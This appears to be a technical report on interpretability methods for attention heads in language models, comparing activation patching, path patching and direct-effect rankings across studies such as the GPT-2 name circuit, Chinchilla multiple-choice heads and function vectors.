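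A successful denoising patch identifies a cross-section of the circuit, meaning a set of activations that together carry all the information needed to produce the output. A circuit can have several cross-sections. In the Nobel circuit, the neuron is one, and the head's output together with the embedding of "Peace" is another. Anything upstream of a restored cross-section can stay corrupted without affecting the answer, so a low denoising score for an early head is weak evidence that the model doesn't use it.

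### "Indirect effect" in causal mediation analysis

Many papers report the result of activation patching as an "indirect effect", although the model recomputes everything after the head. The term comes from causal mediation analysis, which asks how much of a treatment's effect passes through an intermediate variable, the mediator. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a drug that causes headaches. Patients take aspirin for the headaches, and the aspirin also affects their health. The drug's effect through aspirin is indirect, and the rest is direct.

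When they apply this to a language model, the treatment is a change to the prompt and the mediator is a head. The same words then refer to different quantities:

| Term in Vig and colleagues | What changes | Equivalent here |
|---|---|---|
| Total effect | The whole prompt | Total effect of the prompt |
| Direct effect | The prompt, with the head held at its original value | No measure of the head's own influence |
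| Indirect effect | Only the head, which takes its value from the changed prompt | The head's total effect |

The last row describes noising. The effect is indirect relative to the prompt because it passes through the head, and it includes both what the head writes straight to the logits and what it does through later heads. A late head that only writes the answer can therefore have a large "indirect effect" in this sense but an indirect effect of zero as this report uses the term. Vig and colleagues describe keeping "everything else to its original value", which is confusing because their formula fixes only the prompt and the mediator, so later layers can still change.

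Vig and colleagues used the method to study gender bias in GPT-2. One prompt was "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", with "was caring" as the stereotypical continuation and "was screaming" as the alternative. They measured bias as the ratio of the two continuations' probabilities. The treatment changed "she" to "he". To test each head, they kept "she" in the prompt but gave the head the attention weights it had with "he". Because they replaced only these weights and not the head's whole output, the scores reflect where the head attends but leave out what it would have copied from the changed prompt.

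In GPT-2 small, giving ten heads their new attention weights had as large an effect as doing so for all 144 heads. The first six heads selected came from layers 4 and 5, near the middle of the model. The head with the strongest effects in one group attended from the pronoun to the stereotypical candidate, while another head attended to the other candidate.

Many of the remaining 134 heads reduced the effect, so a few heads that all increase it can have the same net effect as a larger group whose effects partly cancel. Interactions between heads were small. In every version of GPT-2 tested, the sum of the effects of patching each head separately was within about 11% of the effect of patching them all together.

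In a related experiment on GPT-2 small, by contrast, the separate effects of individual neurons added up to 4.0, while the effect of all neurons together was 112.3. Part of that gap may come from the use of ratios. If two independent components each triple a ratio, each has an effect of 2, but together they multiply the ratio by nine, which is an effect of 8.

### Selecting function-vector heads

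The best-known use of this score to select heads comes from research on in-context learning, where a model works out a task from examples in its prompt. Given "hot: cold, big: small, fast:", for instance, it should answer "slow". Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, looked for the heads that carry the identity of the task. They first averaged each head's output at the last token over many correct prompts for one task. They then shuffled the answers in the examples, so that the examples no longer demonstrated the task, and inserted the average into the head:

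effect = P(correct answer, with the head patched) − P(correct answer, without the patch)

The mean over prompts and tasks is the head's average indirect effect. It is a denoising score that uses a mean clean value, and it corresponds to a total effect in this report's terms. Like any denoising score, it can miss a head that is useful only together with another. It should also give low scores to heads that carry the answer to one particular question, since averaging over prompts with different answers removes most of that information.

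GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, has 448 heads. Todd and colleagues chose the ten with the highest scores, most of them in the early-middle layers, and summed their average outputs to form a function vector for each task. Adding the task's vector at layer 9 raised GPT-J's average accuracy over six tasks from 5.5% to 57.5% on prompts without examples. The test included only questions that the model could answer when given ten examples.

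The same vector had much less effect when the researchers added it in late layers. It can affect the logits directly from any layer, so most of the benefit of adding it earlier must have depended on later components responding to it. Todd and colleagues likewise conclude that function vectors trigger non-linear computation in later layers.

Later studies adopted the score. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) averaged it over 37 tasks with 100 prompts each. *Multimodal Function Vectors for Visual Relations* (Fu, Goldberg and colleagues, 2026) applied it to two models that take both images and text, OpenFlamingo-4B and Qwen3-VL-4B. Each prompt showed four images with a pair of objects named in each, such as a cup and the object above it, and then asked about a fifth image. In the uninformative version, the four examples showed four different relations, so they did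 not point to any one relation.

The high-scoring heads were again few and lay in the intermediate layers. Fu and colleagues used the top ten for each relation. Accuracy peaked with 6 to 12 heads, then declined as they added lower-ranked ones. On images of objects not used to build the vectors, Qwen3-VL reached 23.3% accuracy with the function vector and no examples, compared with 21.3% with four examples and no vector. For OpenFlamingo, the figures were 11% and 9.4%. Training the vector raised Qwen3-VL's accuracy to 72.2%, but that gain is evidence about the training more than about the choice of heads.

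A head with a high average indirect effect does not necessarily represent the task in a general way. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026) compared the highest-scoring heads with those whose activations encode a concept similarly across prompt formats, such as open-ended and multiple-choice questions. The two groups were in similar layers but shared almost no heads when each was limited to its top 20 or fewer. Patching between formats still selected the heads with high causal scores, so the lack of overlap was not caused by patching within one format.

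Choosing only the heads with the highest scores also leaves out heads that suppress the answer. *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* keeps them by screening heads on the absolute value of their direct scores. It then determines whether each head supports or suppresses the answer by using pairs of interventions in which the demonstrated rule changes.

### The cost and the missing route

Activation patching needs one forward pass per head for every pair of prompts, plus the clean and corrupted runs. Zhang and Nanda averaged over 500 prompts, which means 72,000 patched runs for GPT-2 small's 144 heads. The same experiment on the 5,120 heads of the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla would take 2.56 million runs, each needing far more compute. Patching in both directions doubles the number of runs. Testing every pair of heads for redundancy would take 10,296 runs per prompt even in GPT-2 small.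 Gradient estimates can reduce the compute needed for the single-head scores, but they lose some accuracy.

As the example with heads A, B and C illustrated, more runs of the same kind cannot show which route a head acts through. *HydraHead* freezes later attention outputs, as Wang and colleagues did, to isolate the head's direct effect, including the part that passes through MLPs. Path patching is needed to find which later head received the rest of the effect.

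## Tracing backwards from the output to find indirect heads

Path patching measures how strongly one head affects the output through a chosen later component. A researcher can use it to start from the heads that write the answer, look for the earlier heads that feed them, and repeat the search from those. Wang and colleagues introduced the technique in 2022 and used it to trace the Mary-and-John circuit in GPT-2 small.

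### Four runs for one route

The method needs two prompts, a sender and a receiver. The sender is a head. The receiver is either one input of a later head (its queries, keys or values) or the final residual stream, from which the model computes the logits. Wang and colleagues took their replacement values from a copy of each sentence with three unrelated names, which has no single plausible answer. For one sender and one receiver, the steps are:

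1. Run the model on the new sentence and store the output of every head.
2. Run it on the original sentence and store the same outputs.
3. Run the original sentence again, giving the sender its output from the new sentence and freezing every other head at its original output. The MLPs and layer normalisations recompute. Record the value that the receiver would take under these conditions.
4. Run the original sentence once more, with the sender back at its normal output and the receiver set to the recorded value. Everything after the receiver recomputes.

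The score is how much the logit difference changes between the second and fourth runs. Wang and colleagues averaged it over more than 200 pairs of sentences.

Freezing the other heads in the third run ensures that the sender's change reaches the receiver only along the residual stream or through MLPs. The fourth run restores the sender's normal output so that its other routes carry no change. If the receiver is the final residual stream, the score is the MLP-inclusive direct effect.

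Testing a later head's queries, keys and values separately distinguishes changes in where the head attends from changes in what it copies. The input being tested also determines where the sender must act, because the later head computes its queries at the position where it writes, and its keys and values at the positions it reads from.

Applied to the earlier example with heads A, B and C, where the replacement value is zero and the undisturbed logit difference is 4.2, path patching gives:

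| Route | Logit difference after patching | Change |
|---|---|---|
| A to the output | 4.0 | −0.2 |
| A to B | 2.4 | −1.8 |
| A to C | 4.2 | 0 |
| B to C | 5.4 | +1.2 |

The change of −1.8 for the route from A to B already includes C's compensation, because C recomputes in the last run.

Testing every route in this way takes a lot of computation. GPT-2 small has 9,504 pairs of heads in different layers, and the later head in each pair has three inputs, which makes 28,512 routes even before we distinguish token positions. A backward search avoids most of these tests. Wang and colleagues report seven searches, each with at most 144 possible senders.

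### From the name movers back to the first "John"

Five of the seven searches found heads. In the table, 9.6 means head 6 of layer 9, with both numbers counted from zero.

| Receiver | Where the senders act | Heads found |
|---|---|---|
| Logits | Final "to" | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 (helpful); 10.7, 11.10 (harmful) |
| Name movers' queries | Final "to" | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 |
| Those four heads' values | Second "John" | 0.1, 3.0, 5.5, 6.9 |
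| Those four heads' keys | Second "John" | 0.10, 5.8, 5.9 |
| Induction heads' keys | "went", after the first "John" | 2.2, 4.11 |

The search from the logits measured direct effects. Patching 9.6, 9.9 or 10.0 lowered the logit difference sharply, while patching 10.7 or 11.10 raised it. To check what the three helpful heads (the name movers) do, Wang and colleagues took the residual stream at each name after the first MLP, multiplied it by a head's value and output matrices, and projected the result onto the vocabulary. The name was among the top five tokens in over 95% of cases, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The same test with the sign reversed showed that the two harmful heads lower the score of the names they attend to.

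The search through the name movers' queries found the four heads that direct the name movers' attention away from "John". Patching all four together moved the name movers' attention from "Mary" to the first "John". Wang and colleagues named them S-inhibition heads, where S stands for the subject of the sentence.

On average, these heads place 0.51 of their attention on the second "John". They could be passing on the name to avoid, the position where it first occurred, or both. The researchers separated the two by replacing the heads' outputs with outputs from sentences in which only one kind of information had changed. They used ordinary activation patching here because path patching would have ignored the effects that some of the later name-moving heads have on one another. The table gives the resulting logit differences.

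| Information about the name | Original position | Inverted position |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Unrelated name | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Inverted ("Mary" marked as the subject) | 1.77 | −3.16 |

Inverting the position lowers the logit difference by 4.4 to 4.9, and inverting the name lowers it by about 2. The heads therefore affect the name movers' attention mainly by signalling which position to avoid. The position seems to be relative, since adding words to the start of the sentence made no difference as long as the two "John"s stayed the same distance apart.

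The S-inhibition heads don't attend to the first "John" directly, so they must get its position from heads that act at the second "John". Patching into the S-inhibition heads' values identified four such heads. Two of them, 0.1 and 3.0, attend from the second "John" to the first, and Wang and colleagues call these duplicate-token heads. The other two, 5.5 and 6.9, attend to "went", the word after the first "John". This is typical of induction heads, which attend to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current one. Induction heads normally help the model repeat that following token, but here their output marks the position of the first "John".

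When the researchers patched the duplicate-token and induction heads with outputs from sentences with altered positions, the logit difference fell at least 88% as far as when they patched the S-inhibition heads. Changing the names but not the positions had less than 8% of that effect. The four heads therefore supply the position but not the name, which the S-inhibition heads may read directly from the second "John".

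Patching into the S-inhibition heads' keys identified three more heads with more diffuse attention patterns, one resembling a duplicate-token head and two resembling induction heads. Patching into the S-inhibition heads' queries found nothing significant.

An induction head at the second "John" can recognise "went" as the word after an earlier "John" only if another head has already recorded at "went" which word came before it. Patching into the induction heads' keys at "went" identified heads 2.2 and 4.11. Both attend mainly to the previous token, and on sequences of random tokens they did so more than any other head in the model. A search through the induction heads' queries again found nothing significant.

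The table lists eighteen heads. Ranking heads by direct effect would identify the five in the table's top row. Nine of the other thirteen act before the final position, so their direct effect is zero. The remaining eight heads in the 26-head circuit are backup name movers, which Wang and colleagues found by removing the three name movers and repeating the search from the logits.

### How a threshold at one step affects the next

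A backward search finds an indirect head only if it has already kept a component that the head acts through. Suppose an early head feeds ten later heads, each responsible for 1.5% of the logit difference, and the researcher keeps only heads above 2%. The search discards all ten at its first step, so it never tests the early head, which may account for 15% of the logit difference.

The losses also compound, so a search with a fixed threshold is more likely to miss a head the further back it is. Suppose the receivers kept at each step carry 80% of the influence that passes through that stage. After three steps, the search would measure only 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%, of a typical early head's effect. A head with a true effect of 3% would then score about 1.5% and fall below the same 2% threshold. The search would miss even more of the effect of a head that works mainly through the discarded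 receivers.

Mistaken inclusions do not compound in the same way, because path patching scores a sender by the change in the answer. A head that strongly influences an irrelevant receiver still scores near zero. This suggests using low thresholds in the early steps, although each extra receiver requires more computation and small effects are harder to distinguish from noise.

Thresholds are partly a matter of judgement. Wang and colleagues describe their 2% cut-off for backup heads as arbitrary, and they selected the heads in the other groups by how far those heads stood out in each search.

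Choosing which inputs to follow can also exclude heads. Wang and colleagues did not search the name movers' values, because these heads appear simply to copy the tokens they attend to. They also did not search the keys, reasoning that "Mary" comes too early in the sentence for its key to contain much task-specific information. Both reasons are plausible, but the search would have missed a head that made "Mary" easier to find by writing at that position. They also acknowledge that they do not understand what determines where the S-inhibition heads attend.

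Path patching as used here also misses redundant heads. Like noising, it puts corrupted values into a clean run, so it misses both senders of an OR pair, where either sender is enough on its own.

Choosing candidates by total effect and working out their connections afterwards avoids depending on the direct heads. Rai and Ganguly (2026), in *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, did this with a 16-head transformer that identifies top quarks from the sprays of particles they produce. They set each head's output to zero, kept the six heads whose removal most reduced the model's confidence on top-quark jets, and then measured how strongly these heads affected one another. One first-layer head had the largest effect on all four later heads in the group.

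However, they measured the effect on a later head by how much its output vector changed, not by how much the classification changed. A head can change another's output without affecting the answer. Their measure also includes effects that pass through the heads in between, so it does not isolate a single route. It can suggest an order in which heads pass on information, but the size of an effect is not evidence of how much the task depends on that connection.

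### The same search on a second task

*Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* repeated the backward search on GPT-2 Medium, a larger model in the same family. It first reproduced the circuit for sentences with two names, then traced the circuit for a task in which the model reads a list of coloured objects and must give the colour of one. For example, the prompt might mention a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, then ask for the colour of the pencil. The model always chose one of the three colours but was right only 49.6% of the time.

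The search started from the logits and found mover heads that copy a colour, many of which also copy names in the other task. Patching into the movers' queries led to three main heads that attend to the object in the question and to the word "color", and steer the movers towards the right answer. In the other task, this step led to S-inhibition heads, which steer the movers away from a wrong answer. When the researchers blocked the three heads from attending to the question, accuracy fell to 35%, close to guessing among three colours. Blocking random heads from the same layers in the same way left accuracy at about 50%. Patching into the three heads' values then led to duplicate-token and induction heads, which again overlapped considerably between the tasks.

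The researchers kept the top 2% of heads at each stage and found that the two circuits shared 25 of the 32 heads that appeared in either. Unlike keeping heads whose effect exceeds 2%, this rule keeps the same number of heads whether the effects at a stage are large or small, so it can include weak heads at one stage and exclude stronger ones at another. The researchers caution that they have no exact way to quantify the overlap between circuits.

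On the colour task, the S-inhibition heads spread their attention over several colours, including the right one, and patching them improved the logit difference by 1 to 3%. When the researchers adjusted four attention heads to make the colour circuit behave more like the name circuit, accuracy rose to 93.7%. A search that keeps only the heads that help the model can therefore miss heads that explain why it fails. A researcher studying errors should keep heads with effects of either sign.

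### Sender and receiver scores in HydraHead

*HydraHead* uses a backward search to decide which heads of a model need full attention. Full attention compares each token with every earlier one, which takes a lot of computation in long texts. *HydraHead* replaces it in most heads of Qwen3-1.7B with linear attention, which compresses the earlier text into a summary of fixed size. This takes less computation but makes exact details harder to retrieve, so the goal was to keep full attention in the heads that retrieval depends on.

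They first gave every head a receiver score, which is its direct effect. They then used path patching to give earlier heads a sender score for their influence through the receivers. The senders became receivers for the next round, and the process stopped when new contributions vanished, after about two rounds. A head's score for a capability is

score = max(receiver score, sender score) × consistency

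where consistency is the fraction of test types on which the head's effect reaches 0.01, or 1% of the gap between the clean and corrupted prompts. The researchers averaged the scores for long-text retrieval and general ability.

Taking the maximum allows an indirect head to rank as high as a direct one. It also ranks a head with an effect of 0.04 by each route below a head with 0.05 by one route, although the first head's combined effect may be larger. The quick convergence suggests that retrieval depends on short chains of heads. However, convergence also depends on how small a contribution the search counts as zero, and compounding losses are greatest in the later rounds.

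On retrieval alone, 29 of the model's 448 heads had an average effect of at least 0.01, while 407 were below 0.005. The important heads were scattered, and ten layers contained both important and replaceable heads. The researchers kept full attention in 112 heads, retrained the model, and tested how often it retrieved a fact from a long text. The table gives the model's accuracy when it had one fact to find.

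| Choice of full-attention heads | 16,000–32,000 tokens | 64,000–256,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Random across the model | 59.4% | 33.0% |
| Same positions in every layer | 85.6% | 62.6% |
| Random within each layer | 87.1% | 65.3% |
| Highest scores within each layer | 91.1% | 65.2% |
| Highest scores across the model | 98.7% | 81.7% |

The last row is good evidence that the ranking is informative, though the researchers computed the retrieval scores on shorter versions of the same kind of task. These comparisons do not separate sender scores from receiver scores, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from finding indirect heads.

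The ranking was less reliable with a smaller budget. With only 56 full-attention heads, choosing strictly by score gave 58.1% on the longest texts. Requiring at least one full-attention head in every layer raised this to 81.0%, even though it replaced some high-scoring heads with lower-scoring ones. The scores came from patching single heads or routes in the original model, whereas the conversion changed hundreds of heads at once. Some low-scoring heads may become important only when the model loses many others.

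### Searching each position separately

Wang and colleagues chose the positions for each search by hand and used attention patterns to work out how information moved between them. In *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025) object that this does not scale, leaves room for bias, and relies on attention weights that may not reflect causal influence. Automatic methods avoid these problems by scoring every edge in the model's graph, but they usually sum each edge's scores over all token positions, which can distort the ranking in two ways.

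When an edge's scores are summed across positions, opposite effects cancel and small effects accumulate. An edge that scores +5 at one position and −5 at another gets a total of 0. An edge that scores 0.5 at each of fifteen positions gets 7.5, so it ranks above an edge that scores 5 at the only position where it acts.

Haklay and colleagues measured both problems on the Mary-and-John task in GPT-2 small. To test for cancellation, they compared a ranking of edges by the sum of absolute scores, which prevents cancellation, with a ranking that let scores cancel across positions. The two lists of the top 1% of edges differed by 17.1%, compared with 3.9% for lists made by the same method from different subsets of the data. To test for accumulation, they compared the sum of absolute scores with each edge's largest score at any one position. Those lists differed by 17.5%, compared with 3.6% for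 the control.

Their method scores each edge separately at each position, and adds edges for the links that attention creates between positions. For a head writing at position t and reading from position t′, it replaces one vector at a time, either the query at t or the key or value at t′. It then recomputes the head's output with the softmax included and estimates the effect on the answer:

effect ≈ (new output − old output) · gradient

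The gradient measures how much the answer changes when the head's output changes slightly, so the method doesn't need to rerun the model for every edge. The method also scores all the edges before selecting any, so a sender's score doesn't depend on whether an earlier step kept its receiver. This removes one source of the compounding described above.

Prompts of different lengths are also hard to compare, because the tenth token may be a name in one and a verb in another. The researchers therefore divide each prompt into spans by role, such as the subject or the start year, and add up the scores within each span. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model, defined the spans and assigned the tokens to them. It did this better when it was also told which tokens most affected the model under study. On the year-completion task, it then separated the first two digits of the start year from the last two,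 as human researchers had done. Without that information, it put all four digits in one span. The method requires the spans to come in the same order in every prompt.

Haklay and colleagues measured how often circuits gave the same top prediction as the full model. On GPT-2 small and Llama-3-8B, position-aware circuits reached high agreement with far fewer edges than circuits that ignore position, and the difference was orders of magnitude on the year task. Some of this gain comes from how edges are counted, since a circuit that ignores position must include each of its edges at every position. The position-aware circuits are still more informative for finding indirect heads because they specify where each head acts.

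### What frozen attention patterns leave out

Some tracing methods freeze the attention weights of every head, so that each head's output is a fixed weighted sum of its values, which is much easier to divide into contributions. Freezing the weights also removes every influence that passes through queries or keys, because these affect a head's output only by changing its attention weights.

In an invented example, a name mover places 0.6 of its attention on "Mary" and 0.2 on the first "John". Copying "Mary" adds 5 to the logit difference per unit of attention, and copying "John" subtracts 5, so the head contributes 5 × (0.6 − 0.2) = 2. Patching an S-inhibition head changes both weights to 0.4, and the contribution falls to 0. If the attention weights are frozen, the contribution stays at 2 and the S-inhibition head appears to have no effect through the name mover.

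In GPT-2 small, a backward search with frozen attention would go from the name movers to the values at "Mary" and then to the word itself. It would miss all thirteen indirect heads in the table of searches through the name movers, because those heads act through the name movers' queries. Path patching can find them because it lets the receiver's attention weights change, even though it freezes the outputs of the other heads to isolate a route.

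The omission affected Anthropic's attribution graphs, diagrams of how a model processes a single prompt. Their nodes are features, which are directions in the model's activations that often correspond to a recognisable concept, and their edges show the influence of one feature on another. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) explains that the original graphs froze attention and could therefore miss the most important part of a computation. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The original graph had a strong edge from the first "Sally" to the answer but did not show why the model attended to that word.

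Their solution starts from the matching score between the query at position q and the key at position k:

score = (W_Q x_q) · (W_K x_k)

If x_q is a sum of parts f_1, f_2, … and x_k is a sum of parts g_1, g_2, …, the score is the sum of (W_Q f_i) · (W_K g_j) over all pairs. Each term measures how much one part at the query position and one part at the key position together add to the head's attention score. Kamath and colleagues use features, a bias and whatever the features do not capture as the parts. The outputs of earlier heads would also work as parts, if we hold any normalisation fixed.

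To find which heads to examine, they also calculate how much of each edge passes through each head. This is difficult when the two features an edge connects are many layers apart, because the number of possible chains of heads grows exponentially with the number of layers between them. They therefore trace features from one layer to the next, so that only one head at a time can lie between two features. The drawback is that the effects of MLPs are no longer linear, and the results may hold only for the prompt being studied.

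In the "Aunt Sally" example, the heads that copied the name responded to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. An earlier group of heads had moved the information about "Aunt" onto the first "Sally", much as previous-token heads supply information to induction heads in GPT-2 small. As a test, the researchers suppressed the aunt-or-uncle feature at "Sally", but only where it entered the keys of the relevant heads. The model then predicted other typical names for aunts. They had to intervene on roughly 3 to 10% of all heads, but fewer than half as many were enough when they froze the attention patterns of the others. They suspect that later heads otherwise compensate by attending to "Sally" themselves.

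Frozen attention was even less informative when the model answered yes or no to "The color of a banana is yellow?" and to the same question with "red". In both graphs, the features that represented a correct or incorrect statement received similar inputs from the word "banana", but through different heads. One group of heads attended to "banana" when the colour matched and another when it did not. Changing "yellow" towards "red" in these heads' queries reduced the first group's attention to "banana", increased the second group's, and changed the answer from "Yes" to "No".

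The expansion explains attention scores but not the final attention weights, which also depend on the scores at other positions. A head can attend more to one word because that word's score rose or because the scores of other words fell. Kamath and colleagues can calculate the negative terms at every position, but they have to find the important ones by hand. In the Mary-and-John circuit, the S-inhibition heads work mainly by reducing attention to "John", so an analysis of the score for "Mary" alone could miss them.

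## Measuring direct and total effect in the same model

To find out how often direct and total effects disagree, a researcher has to measure both on the same components. In 2023, Lieberum and colleagues did this for the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla, which has 80 layers of 64 heads each. They calculated direct effects for every head and MLP, but measured total effects for only 45 of them.

### Choosing 45 components by direct effect

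The model answered multiple-choice questions from six topics in MMLU, a benchmark of about 16,000 exam-style questions. Each prompt listed four answers labelled (A) to (D) and ended with "Answer: (", so the next token should be a letter.

Choosing the right letter is a separate skill from identifying the right answer. On the full benchmark, with five solved examples in the prompt, Chinchilla 70B chose the right letter 68% of the time. The 7B version scored 26%, about the same as guessing, but reached 32% when the researchers scored it on the text of the answers. The smaller model seems to have been able to identify some right answers without being able to match them to their letters. Lieberum and colleagues studied how the larger model does this matching, not how it identifies the right answer.

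They scored each component by projecting its output at the final token onto the four letters and subtracting its mean contribution to all four from its contribution to the correct one. When they averaged the scores over 128 prompts, a few components scored fairly high, with a long tail of low scores. Just 45 of the 5,200 components (32 heads and 13 MLPs) accounted for 80% of the summed positive scores. This sum excludes components with negative scores, so the 80% is not a share of the model's final preference for the correct letter.

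The head with the largest direct effect was L40 H62 (head 62 of layer 40). This head is halfway through the model, so a circuit's last steps need not be in the last layers.

L40 H62 is one of what Lieberum and colleagues call correct letter heads, which attend from the final token to the label of the right answer and copy it. Other heads on the list attend mostly to one fixed letter, or about equally to all four. Most of the fixed-letter heads behave the same way whichever answer is right, so they could not answer the questions by themselves. Most of the 13 MLPs contribute strongly when one or two particular letters are correct, and have little or even a harmful effect otherwise.

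### Patching the same 45 components

To measure total effects, the researchers ran a denoising test on pairs of prompts with different right answers. They ran the first prompt with one component's output replaced by its output on the second, and recorded how much the logit of the second prompt's answer rose relative to the mean logit of the four answer letters. If the first answer is B and the second is D, replacing the output of a component that carries the answer should move the model towards D.

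The two measures would differ even for a head with no indirect effect. Suppose a head adds 3 to the correct letter and subtracts 1 from each of the others, so its direct effect is 3. Replacing its output on the B prompt with its output from the D prompt raises its contribution to D from −1 to 3, which makes its total effect 4. With pairs like these, the total effect of a purely direct head should be about a third larger than its direct effect.

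The total effects were only loosely related to the direct effects. The two components with the largest direct effects had much smaller total effects, although the difference in baselines should have made them larger. Lieberum and colleagues suggest that later parts of the model may weaken logits that are too strong, but did not test this. They also mention possible side effects of mixing activations from two prompts, and of holding the normalisation fixed when calculating direct effects. McGrath and colleagues found a similar disagreement between the direct and total effects of whole layers in the 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla.

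L24 H18 differed in the other direction, with a small direct effect and a very large total effect.

The effects varied a lot between prompts, which the averages don't show. Over 1,024 prompts, L30 H26 had a median total effect of zero but a substantial effect on some prompts. When B was the right answer, almost all 45 components had negative total effects, which means inserting their outputs from a question with answer B made B less likely. The researchers could not explain this, though they suspected that other components were compensating for the patch.

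In principle, they recommend keeping only components that also have a high total effect, but they did not apply this filter because the total effects were erratic. The final list is therefore based on direct effects, although patching all 45 components together recovered most of the model's performance.

### How L24 H18 affects the answer

Each label comes before its answer text, so the vector at "(C)" cannot contain information about the text of answer C. But the correct letter heads attend to the labels, not the texts, so some other component has to provide the information that determines which label they select.

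Lieberum and colleagues used path patching to look for it. They replaced each earlier component's output at the final token only where it entered the query of a correct letter head, then measured how much that head attended to each letter. L24 H18 had the largest and most consistent effect. The results suggest the following sequence:

1. L24 H18 attends from the final token to the end of the right answer's text, and writes a vector that indicates which answer it is.
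2. The correct letter heads read this vector through their queries and attend to the matching label.
3. They copy the letter from that label and raise its logit.

L24 H18 thus resembles the S-inhibition heads in GPT-2 small, except that it steers later heads towards the right item instead of away from a wrong one.

Two other heads, L19 H51 and L26 H20, also attend to the text of the right answer, and the researchers call all three "content gatherers". Their attention sometimes splits between several answers, perhaps when the model is unsure. Three more heads with strong effects on the queries attend mostly to the last two tokens. They may clean up or amplify what the content gatherers write, but this is speculation.

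The vector seems to encode something like "second item in the list". The part of the queries and keys that separates the four labels fits in three dimensions, and using only those dimensions did no measurable harm. When the labels were random capital letters instead of A to D, patching the reduced queries and keys recovered only a third to a half of the loss, so the signal is partly specific to the usual labels.

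Path patching here measured the effect on the later heads' attention, not on the answer. The large total effect of L24 H18 independently shows that this head matters for the answer, but the evidence for L19 H51 and L26 H20 is weaker.

### What the comparison could not find

L24 H18 was included in the comparison only because its direct effect, though small, was large enough to put it among the 45. A stricter cut-off might have excluded it. Ranking by direct effect probably left out the other two content gatherers, since Lieberum and colleagues report that among the heads with high direct effects, only L24 H18 and L28 H23 took much information from outside the introduction, the labels and the last few tokens. If so, the researchers never measured the total effects of those two content gatherers.

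Testing only the components with the largest direct effects can show which of them matter less than they seem to, but not how many other components have a large total effect and almost no direct effect. It also excludes everything that happens at earlier tokens. For example, MLPs in the early and middle layers write each letter's identity at its label, where the correct letter heads read it.

Selecting components this way can also make the measures seem to agree less than they do. Most of the 5,200 components probably have little effect of either kind, so the measures would agree about them, but comparing only the top 45 leaves these components out. The loose relationship among the 45 is therefore weak evidence of how well the two rankings agree overall.

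The restriction cut the number of patched runs more than a hundredfold. A small random sample of the remaining heads would have been a poor substitute, because if ten of them had large total effects, a sample of 300 would contain fewer than one of the ten on average.

### Errors in both directions

Agarwal and colleagues made a similar comparison while looking for the source of sign errors in five models that calculated 4×4 determinants and integrated by parts. They selected solutions in which the model wrote a wrong plus or minus but otherwise calculated correctly, and fed each solution back to the model up to the wrong sign. They measured the written sign's lead, which is its logit minus the other sign's.

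The table compares each head's direct effect with the change in this lead when the researchers removed the head's output at that position. Removing a head that acted only directly, with an effect of 2, would lower the lead by about 2.

| Head | Problems | Direct effect | Change after removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4, L36H33 | Determinants | 2.89 | −0.46 |
| Phi-4, L36H33 | Integrals | 3.99 | −0.23 |
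| Mistral-Small, L38H7 | Integrals | 0.87 | −0.05 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, L77H44 | Determinants | 0.36 | −0.17 |
| Gemma-3-27B, L60H5 | Integrals | about 0 | −1.01 |
| Gemma-3-27B, L60H4 | Integrals | −0.01 | +1.36 |

For Mistral and Qwen, the removals used a separate set of errors from the direct effects.

The Phi head had the largest direct effect of any head in the study, larger than that of any single MLP in Phi. Removing it made little difference, and repeating the test gave changes of only +0.01 and −0.04, possibly because other components also wrote the sign. Phi's preference for the wrong sign was spread over about 15 late MLP layers, and on determinants its median lead was 17.8 logits.

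Another possibility is that the replacement left most of the head's contribution in place. One appendix describes the removal as setting the head's output to zero, while another describes replacing it with its mean. Using the mean would preserve any contribution that the head makes on every problem, so the measured total effect could be close to zero even if later components did not compensate.

The two Gemma heads, by contrast, wrote almost nothing in the direction that separates plus from minus, but removing one weakened the wrong sign and removing the other strengthened it. The changes were smaller on a second set of integrals (−0.45 and +0.51).

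Both heads are in layer 60 of a model whose last layer is 61, so even a head this close to the output can act almost entirely indirectly. The measurements are consistent with the researchers' explanation that later MLPs respond to these heads, but attention heads in the last layer could also respond, and removing a head cannot show which later component did. Freezing the last layer's heads while letting the MLPs recompute would separate the MLPs' response from that of the heads.

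These heads were also important relative to the rest of their model. On the second set of integrals, removing L60H5 alone had about half the effect of removing the sign direction from all of Gemma's main MLPs at once (0.45 against 0.91). Removing all the Gemma heads classed as supporting the wrong sign reduced the lead by 0.80 and flipped the sign in 5 of 73 cases.

This study has the same selection problem as the Chinchilla study. Agarwal and colleagues ranked heads by direct effect and tested between 5 and 12 of them in each experiment, including controls from the middle of the ranking. In Gemma, all the scores were so close to zero that their order meant little, so finding the two influential heads was partly luck. An earlier head with a larger total effect could easily have gone untested.

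### Choosing heads to enforce a system prompt

In *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time*, Zeng, Lee and colleagues (2026) used direct effects to choose which heads to steer. They looked at prompts in which the system message, usually written by a developer, conflicts with the user's message. For example, the system message might ask for an answer in English and the user for one in French. Models are supposed to follow the system message, but often follow the user.

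For each head, the researchers measured how much the system instruction and the user's instruction each contributed, through that head, to the logit of the first token the model was about to produce. They selected the heads where the user's instruction contributed more by at least a set margin, so the number of heads selected could vary from one prompt to the next. In those heads, they multiplied the value vectors at the system instruction by 3.5 and those at the user's instruction by 0.25.

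Without steering, Llama-3.1-8B followed the system instruction in 7 to 11% of cases, depending on the type of prompt. The table shows the results with steering.

| Heads steered | Simple | Simple, within a task | Detailed | Detailed, within a task | Repetitive outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selected by direct effect | 83.5% | 85.6% | 79.8% | 79.2% | 0.02% |
| All heads | 83.9% | 86.3% | 81.2% | 80.6% | 0.29% |

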